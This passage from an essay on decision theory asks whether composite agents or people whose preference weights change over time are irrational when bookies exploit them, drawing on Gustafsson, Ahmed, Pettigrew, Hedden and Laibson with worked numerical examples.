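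This might be a bad deal for one of them if one kind of offer is much more common than the other. Wentworth and Lorell therefore use a lottery to decide whether each man gives up his veto. John's concession makes anchovy more frequent and David's makes it less frequent, so the probabilities can be chosen to keep its frequency the same. On average, the contract then only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones.

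The same trick works whenever a group prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. If no such trio remains, a utility function can represent the group's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that, unless bargaining breaks down, only groups whose preferences can be represented this way have no further contracts to sign.

The argument has several acknowledged gaps. John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they also planned ahead while trading, the value of a mushroom pizza would depend on the time left to exchange it, so the contract would have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking. And if they disagreed about which offers were likely, there might be no probabilities both would accept.

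The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who had proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down, objects in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that a group can avoid the waste without completing its preferences. Under what he calls the Caprice Rule, a group never makes a series of trades if another available series would be better for some member and worse for none. It picks arbitrarily among the rest. If John and David have mushroom and know that they can trade it for anchovy and then for pepperoni, the rule requires them to make the first trade but lets them stop there or go on.

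The Caprice Rule requires foresight. Thornley replies that a group without foresight doesn't know that it missed the pepperoni, and so has no reason to change its preferences. A designer with foresight could complete the group's preferences from outside, as Wentworth and Lorell suggest, but that doesn't show that the group would complete them itself.

Completing the preferences would not always help either. Suppose a group without foresight has no preference between A and B. With probability 0.5, choosing A will make it miss a better version of A; otherwise, choosing B will make it miss a better version of B. If the group chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing out is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is.

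A composite with changing weights has complete preferences at every date, so it can't use the Caprice Rule as a tiebreaker as John and David can, and following the rule could mean choosing an option with a lower W. The members' motive for signing a contract does carry over. Where the composite's two choices gave the members (4, 4), both would have signed a contract for (8, 8). But if the composite holds A and can swap it for B for free at date 1, no contract benefits both members, and the argument gives them no reason to fix the weights.

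### Competition among bookies

The bookie could charge six euros for protection partly because it had no competitors. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in competitive equilibrium nobody makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, even if their preferences change over time and they have false beliefs about their own future behaviour.

In an example from Laibson's notes, a person has 3, 2 and 1 units to consume on days 1, 2 and 3. On day 1 they score a stream of consumption as ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, and on day 2 they score what is left as ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃. Days 2 and 3 count equally at first, but once day 2 arrives it counts twice as much as day 3. The person is naive and trades with arbitrageurs, dealers who try to profit from other people's trades.

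| | One arbitrageur | Competing arbitrageurs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After the trade on day 1 | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After the trade on day 2 | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

A single arbitrageur offers just enough to make each trade acceptable and keeps about a third of a unit overall. If arbitrageurs compete, they offer better prices until consumption on one day trades one for one with consumption on another, so the person still changes their mind but loses nothing by it.

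Laibson adds that even a single arbitrageur would get nothing from a sophisticated person here. The split of 2 and 1 is already the one the person will want on day 2, so on day 1 they have no later trade to guard against. The composite also had foresight, but it paid six euros because it started with A and knew that it would want B.

If many bookies can supply A and B at the same cost, competition drives the price of a swap to zero. The composite would also have no reason to buy protection from one bookie, since the others could still sell it B. It can still buy a lock, and competition among locksmiths should push the price down to what a lock costs to make. With a cheap lock the members get close to (10, 0), and without one they get (0, 10). Competition removes the bookie's profit, but members 1 and 2 still disagree about whether to buy the lock.

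Besides known and fixed prices, the theorem requires each period's consumption to contribute separately to utility, as Selden and Wei explain. *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version by Yariv and Laibson (2004), adds that if trading is costly, people can plausibly lose in this way only when they mispredict their own behaviour. With a small fee per trade, for example, the naive person in the table would pay two fees and end up with (3, 2, 1) again.

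Even without a money pump, competition can also leave someone worse off on every day, judged by their preferences on that day. In Laibson's second example, a sophisticated person starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5) to consume over three days and, trading at one-for-one prices, ends up with (3, 2, 1). On day 1 they score this at 1.45 and the starting amounts at 1.47. On day 2 they score what is left at 0.69, against 0.90 if they had never traded. On day 3 they consume 1 instead of 1.5. They trade on day 1 because they know that on day 2 they will use up some of what they saved for day 3.

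Locking in the starting amounts would have been better on all three days. But on day 1 the person would rather trade to (3, 1.5, 1.5) and lock that in, since it scores 1.50. On day 2 that lock would score only 0.61, which is worse than having no lock. Easy commitment therefore raises the question of consent again, because whoever chooses the lock uses that day's weights.

People who misjudge themselves can do badly even when suppliers compete. *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* models borrowers who underestimate how much they will later want to put off repayment. It finds that they borrow too much from competitive lenders, and that their choice of contract also hurts the later self who has to start repaying. Longer contracts may reduce the damage from present bias. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) find that consumption under such contracts is smooth in every period except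 the last. The last period matters less as the contract gets longer, so the welfare loss eventually disappears.

Competition also gives no one a strong reason to warn the naive. In Laibson's example, an account costs a bank €100 to run and half the customers fail to foresee €40 in extra fees, so competing banks charge €80 for it. A new bank could explain the fees and offer an honest account for €100. But a customer who understands the explanation can stay with the old bank and spend €10 worth of effort avoiding the fees, at a total cost of €90. Someone who warned a naive composite about the basic pump would have the same problem. Once the composite understood its weight schedule, it could keep B for free and would not need to buy anything from whoever had warned it.

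## Whether being exploitable makes the composite irrational

A composite with foresight but no resolve and no lock pays the bookie six euros to be left alone with A. This loss alone does not show that the composite is irrational, because people lose money for many reasons, most of which are no sign of irrationality. To criticise the composite's preferences, one needs an argument that a fault in them caused the loss.

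### From a loss to a fault

Gustafsson gives arguments of this kind for each condition of expected utility theory. In each, he takes a supposed requirement of rationality, such as the ban on cyclic preferences, and describes a possible situation in which someone who violates it, but is otherwise rational, pays for something they could have kept for free. Since they knew the whole decision problem in advance and reasoned well, the fault must lie in their preferences. When the professor with cyclic preferences pays the dean $20 at the first offer, Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational given those preferences, and criticises the preferences themselves.

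Suppose an agent knows what offers are coming, could end up with some good by refusing them all, and prefers that good to the same good with less money. According to the Principle of Unexploitability, it is irrational for this agent to follow a plan that ends with the good and less money.

That covers people who actually meet an exploiter. To cover everyone else, Gustafsson uses the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability: if a combination of preferences would force you to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then it is irrational to have that combination in any situation. Gustafsson argues that there is no "rational luck", so whether you are rational shouldn't depend on whether you happen to meet an exploiter.

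The composite that pays six euros seems to violate the first principle. It knows both offers, it could refuse both, and on both dates it prefers A for free to A at a cost of six euros. A defender might say that the composite could never refuse both offers, because at date 0 it couldn't make itself refuse B at date 1. Gustafsson considers the same excuse for the professor and answers that the professor can't rely on his later choices because his preferences are cyclic, so the excuse only confirms that those preferences are the problem. One could likewise say the composite can't rely on its later choices because its weights will change.

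The second principle is harder to apply. The professor has all his cyclic preferences at once and keeps them throughout, whereas the composite's preferences conflict only between dates. The principle counts against the composite only if preferences from different dates form a single "combination". Gustafsson doesn't claim that they do, and he remarks that nothing seems irrational about revising one's preferences.

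A critic of the composite therefore needs a further premise, perhaps that an agent is irrational if it foresees a change in its preferences and the earlier and later preferences together would make it pay for what it could have kept for free. This premise is strong, because it implies that every foreseen switch of preference makes an agent irrational, whatever the cause. One of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, would like a tenth of his pension to go to charity, but knows that after he retires he will want his children to have it. If the pension scheme allowed it, a bookie could charge him once to opt in and once to opt out. Few people would call Fernando irrational just for expecting to change his mind.

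### Fading connections

In *Rationality and Future Discounting*, Ahmed (2018) defends a conclusion of this sort for one kind of change. He criticises Parfit's idea that your concern for your later selves can reasonably fade as your psychological connections to them weaken.

Ahmed starts from the fact that some of these connections break faster than others. Suppose half of a person's present memories and 80% of their present character traits survive each day. If memories and traits matter equally, the person's concern for the self t days away is proportional to 0.5ᵗ + 0.8ᵗ. Constantine and Patience discounted by the same formula as a couple, with 0.5ᵗ coming from Constantine and 0.8ᵗ from Patience. A bookie can exploit the person in the same way if they apply the formula afresh each morning, as the couple did.

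Ahmed exaggerates the numbers in his example to make the loss easy to see. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she values a Thursday unit at 0.8 of a Wednesday unit, so she gives up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 on Thursday. By Tuesday she values a Thursday unit at only 0.2 of a Wednesday unit, so she gives up 40 units on Thursday for 10 on Wednesday. She now has 50 units on each day.

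Foresight doesn't stop her from being exploited, since she will accept Tuesday's trade whatever she does on Monday. If she refuses Monday's trade, she will end up with 70 and 20, which on Monday is worth 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 86. She accepts it because she will then end up with 50 and 50, which on Monday is worth 50 + 0.8 × 50 = 90.

Ahmed concludes that this way of discounting is "plausibly irrational", because Alice cheats herself out of future well-being. He also applies the argument to a person whose decisions average the outputs of two mental systems, one patient and one impatient. Both systems end up worse off by their own standards, if it means anything to say that about a system, Ahmed adds. This model of a person is close to Jackson and Yariv's suggestion that one person may be adding up several motives.

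The argument assumes that Alice discounts in the same way from every starting date. If she became more patient at just the right rate, nobody could exploit her, just as nobody can exploit a composite that follows its plan weights. Ahmed finds such a change hard to justify, because how long Alice has already lived seems irrelevant to how much she should care about next week. Millner and Heal's example of the twins suggests one way to justify it for groups, since a member who has already spent her share may have a smaller claim on what remains.

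Pettigrew has a different answer for individuals, objecting only to the final step of the argument, from being exploitable to being irrational. On Parfit's view, Alice can reasonably care more about the next day's self on the day her first child is born than on an ordinary day in March, because she forms many more memories that will last until the next morning. But Pettigrew accepts that all of Alice's days could be ordinary ones, and that she would then be exploitable.

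### The comparison with Dutch books

Pettigrew's objection relies on a comparison with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money however things turn out. Suppose you are 90% confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet. Your credences are incoherent, because anyone under five feet is also under six. You would buy a bet for £9 that pays £10 if Andi is under five feet, and sell a bet for £4 that pays £10 if Andi is under six feet. If Andi is under five feet, the two payouts cancel, and if Andi is over six feet, neither bet pays out, so you lose £5 in both cases. If Andi's height is in between, only the bet you sold pays out, and you lose £15.

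Christensen (1996) reports that many people think a rule about what to believe doesn't follow from guaranteed betting losses, because no clever bookie knows your credences and can compel you to bet. Pettigrew agrees that the sure loss isn't enough. He adds that no other credences would serve you better in every situation. For example, if you were only 70% confident that Andi is under five feet, you would turn down a £9 bet that Andi is, and you would miss a profit of £1 if Andi is that short.

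Pettigrew instead objects to incoherent credences because of how they perform on average over all the bets you might face. He draws on technical results by Mark Schervish and others, which a simple case can illustrate. Somebody offers you a bet on each of the two claims about Andi. Each bet pays £10 if the claim is true, and its price is picked at random between £0 and £10. You buy whenever the price is below your credence times £10. With a credence of p, you gain 10p − 5p² pounds on average if the claim is true and lose 5p² pounds on average if it is false. The table compares your credences with coherent ones of 0.65 in both claims.

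| Andi's height | Average result with 0.9 and 0.4 | Average result with 0.65 and 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Under five feet | £8.15 | £8.78 |
| Between five and six feet | −£0.85 | £2.28 |
| Over six feet | −£4.85 | −£4.23 |

The coherent credences do better whatever Andi's height is. The general theorem guarantees that incoherent credences always have a rival like this.

Pettigrew doubts that anyone could give a similar argument against changing preferences. With bets, you value money the same way throughout, so you have one standpoint for judging how well each set of credences did. If you prefer one musical in the morning and another in the afternoon, the same result looks good by your morning preferences and bad by your afternoon preferences.

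Some defenders of Dutch book arguments say that the bets matter only because they expose an inconsistency in your credences. Pettigrew replies that this defence can't help here, because everyone can already see that the morning's preference conflicts with the afternoon's. The question is whether that sort of conflict is irrational.

Gustafsson has an answer to one part of this, Pettigrew's complaint that you have no reason to expect the particular offers that would exploit you. Given the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, it doesn't matter how unlikely those offers are. Gustafsson also doesn't claim that preferences without cycles are more useful, so he doesn't need to find any that do better in every situation.

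Requiring an alternative that always does better would be too demanding. Any ranking without a cycle must disagree with the professor about at least one pair of contracts, and he might face a choice between just those two. The new ranking would then serve him worse by his own preferences. So if the lack of an always-better alternative excused changing preferences, it would excuse cyclic ones too. Pettigrew's point about the missing standpoint is stronger.

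### Equal weights and alienation

A person could avoid exploitation by giving fixed weights to all their past, present and future selves. Pettigrew thinks the only principled choice would be to weight them all equally, and he finds the result unattractive. You have a great deal in common with your present self and hardly anything with your self in fifty years. A theory that requires you to count both equally would seem to you like "an alien set of demands", a phrase Pettigrew takes from Peter Railton's discussion of utilitarianism. A utilitarian can reply that morality is supposed to take us beyond our own point of view, but Pettigrew sees no reason why a theory of rational choice should do that.

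Equal weights also seem to have odd implications for career choice. People in many jobs adapt their values to their work, as the police recruit does. If every self counts equally, you may have to choose whichever job your later selves would come to like most, however little it appeals to you now.

Alienation is less of a worry for a couple, because both members are present on both dates and neither has to defer to a stranger fifty years away. A couple may also have a principled reason for fixed but unequal weights, such as an agreement they made when they moved in together.

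### Two people and one bookie

In an earlier paper, *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), David Christensen criticised Dutch books made of bets placed at different times. His objection was that a bookie can also make a sure profit from two people who merely disagree. Suppose a wife is 70% confident that it will rain tomorrow and her husband is 30% confident. A bookie gives the husband £3.10 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains, and sells the wife an identical one for £6.90. The bookie makes £3.80 whatever the weather, but that doesn't make it irrational for them to disagree.

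A single person must give the same credence to two logically equivalent claims. *Should we agree?* (2022), a blog post about arguments for consensus, points out that the standard betting argument for this has the same structure as an argument that two people must give the same credence to one claim.

The argument from averages also applies to the couple. If the wife and husband each face one bet on rain at a random price, they gain £7.10 between them on average if it rains and lose £2.90 if it doesn't. With credences of 0.5 each, they would do better either way, gaining £7.50 or losing £2.50. So even the test Pettigrew accepts for a single set of credences cannot show that two sets must match, unless people are irrational whenever they disagree.

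The composite at date 0 and the composite at date 1 are less like the wife and husband than a defender might claim. The couple in the example may have seen different forecasts, and each may be betting their own money, while the composite has the same information, members and money on both dates. It is more like two trustees who run one fund in alternate years. If one pays a fee to buy shares that the other then pays a fee to sell, the beneficiaries have a good complaint about how the fund is run, even if neither trustee has reasoned badly.

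### One date at a time

Some philosophers would readily accept the comparison with two people. Doody describes a view called time-slice rationality, on which every basic requirement of rationality concerns how a person is at a single time. On this view, rationality should guide you, and you can be guided only by what you can now take into account. A rule telling you to follow yesterday's plan is useless if you have forgotten the plan. You could instead follow the plan you believe you made, but that rule is about your present beliefs. Doody stays neutral on whether the view is right. Pettigrew also refers approvingly to Sarah Moss, whose work on changing one's mind offers another argument that exploitability doesn't imply irrationality.

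Hedden (2013), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, argues that rationality can only require you to take one of your options, and that your options at any moment are the decisions you can make then. A series of choices spread over forty years isn't one of them. So preferences aren't irrational just because they lead to a bad series.

One of his examples adapts a story of Parfit's about a Russian nobleman. At twenty, the nobleman is a fervent left-winger who knows that he will be an equally fervent right-winger by the time he inherits $100,000 at sixty. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes, and at sixty he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. He makes both donations, which cancel out, though at both ages he would prefer making neither to making both.

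Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, calls this a Prisoner's Dilemma with yourself. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if both inform than if neither does. The composite that ended up with (4, 4) instead of (8, 8) is in the same position, because on each date it took the option that was better by that day's weights whatever it did on the other date.

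Fullhart argues that a theory isn't defective just because people who follow it do worse by its own standards. In a prisoner's dilemma, one can consistently advise each suspect to inform and also believe that both would be better off if neither did. The advice is still clear, and it can still be used to criticise someone who ignores it.

Hedden uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to defend people who fall victim to money pumps. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma arises only because the suspects want different things, whereas the agent in his decision trees wants the same things throughout, so its earlier and later selves should have no trouble cooperating. This reply defends Gustafsson's own arguments well, but it doesn't apply to the composite, which wants different things on different dates. Hedden's comparison can therefore still be used to defend the composite.

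Some losses are irrational even under time-slice rationality. The naive composite in the basic pump has enough information to predict that it will pay again to get B back. Buying A is therefore a mistake at date 0, even without a rule linking the two dates. A composite that foresees everything and pays six euros for protection makes no such mistake on either date.

According to Doody, paying for a swap and then paying to undo it looks so foolish because people want to tell flattering but believable stories about themselves. The game-show contestant who changed their mind about the holidays could have hidden the change by taking home the box with the voucher, but instead showed their fickleness openly.

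Doody compares this with a second game show, where a die roll decides which box contains which prize. You put the voucher in the box with a five-in-six chance of holding the prize you want. The prize turns out to be in the other box, so you take that box and lose the voucher. The result is just as bad, but nobody thinks you were irrational. The audience knew about the die, and you had nothing to hide.

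If Doody is right, our feeling that the composite is silly is poor evidence that it is irrational. But this explains only how the behaviour looks to us. The members are still six euros poorer, and they would mind the loss even if no one else knew about it.

### When the weights are credences

A foreseeable change is harder to defend if the weights measure confidence in different moral views. Such a change conflicts with Reflection, the principle that today's credence should be the average of the credences you expect to have later. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed it in 1984 in a more exact form. Write P₀(H) for your credence in a claim H today and P₁(H) for your credence in it later. Reflection requires that

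P₀(H | P₁(H) = x) = x,

where the left-hand side is your credence in H today on the supposition that your later credence will be x.

Suppose a composite's credence in one moral view is due to fall from 0.7 to 0.3. At date 0, a bookie can sell it a ticket for €6.90 that pays €10 if the view is true, then buy the ticket back at date 1 for €3.10. The bookie doesn't need to settle the bet, because the composite no longer has the ticket, so the scheme works even though nobody could settle a bet on morality.

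As with the husband and wife, the loss alone does little to prove irrationality. You know what you had for breakfast today, and you know that in a year you will be much less sure. A bookie could exploit that, but it would be ridiculous to become less sure now. Reflection is plausible only when you expect to reach your later credence by learning and reasoning well.

This limit doesn't help the police recruit who expects to absorb her colleagues' outlook. Suppose she is 70% confident in a morality that prizes independence, and knows that after a year at the station she will be 30% confident in it. She can't endorse both her present credence and her later one. If her colleagues' opinions are evidence about morality, she already knows those opinions and should lower her confidence today. If they aren't evidence, she expects social pressure to distort her judgement and has a reason to guard against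 it.

The couple whose main earner retires in June escape this criticism because there is no fact that their weights could be wrong about. (The recruit's problem likewise depends on there being something for her moral credences to be right or wrong about.)

### A standpoint the members share

Pettigrew said that changing preferences leave no single standpoint for judging the results. This is less true of a composite, because its members want the same things on both dates and only their weights change. They can judge the results by Pareto dominance, which doesn't depend on the weights. But this standard is partial, because it can't rank two outcomes when one member gains and the other loses.

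Fixed equal weights did better for both members than changing weights in the example with two choices, but, as Pettigrew's argument implies, they don't do so in every situation. If only the first choice arises, the composite with changing weights takes (4, 0) and the composite with equal weights takes (0, 8), so member 1 gets 0 instead of 4 under equal weights.

But Pettigrew didn't require that of coherent credences either. He compared credences by their average results, and one can do the same for weights. Suppose that on each date the composite must give either x units to member 1 or y units to member 2, where x and y are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If one member has k times the other's weight, with k at least 1, the favoured member gets 5 − 5/(3k²) units on average and the other gets 10/(3k). Adding up the two dates gives these totals:

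| Weights at date 0, then date 1 | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3), then (0.3, 0.7) | 6.12 | 6.12 |
| (0.5, 0.5) on both dates | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| (0.7, 0.3) on both dates | 9.39 | 2.86 |
| (0.5, 0.5), then (0.3, 0.7) | 4.76 | 8.03 |

Both members do better on average with equal fixed weights than with changing weights. The composite's rankings at date 0 and date 1 both favor the fixed weights, so it doesn't matter which ranking we use. This closely resembles the argument from averages against incoherent credences, which Pettigrew thought had no counterpart for preferences.

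The calculation depends on how likely each choice is assumed to be. With other odds, the fixed weights that benefit both members might not be equal. Schervish's method shares this weakness, since it also needs a way to average over the bets you might face. A more serious limit is that many of Pettigrew's examples have no stable set of members. For example, whether someone joins the police affects what their later selves will value, so the choice partly determines whose interests there are to compare.

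The last row of the table supports the defender. If the composite switches to equal weights at date 0 but keeps its scheduled weights at date 1, member 1 loses and member 2 gains. By the scheduled date 0 weights, the score falls from 6.12 to 0.7 × 4.76 + 0.3 × 8.03 = 5.74. Both members benefit only if the weights change on both dates, and the composite cannot improve the outcome, judged by its scheduled weights for either date, by changing that date's weights alone.

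Ahmed's side can therefore still criticize the weight schedule. Over a wide enough range of choices, it wastes something that both members want, so they have good reason to replace it before it takes effect. If the weights are credences, the critic can also ask which of them the composite takes to be right. Pettigrew and Hedden can still maintain that a composite with foresight chooses rationally on each date, given its weights at the time. To show otherwise, a critic would have to defend a requirement that preferences on different dates fit together, and explain why it applies to the couple from March to June when Fernando may still expect to care more about his children when he is old.
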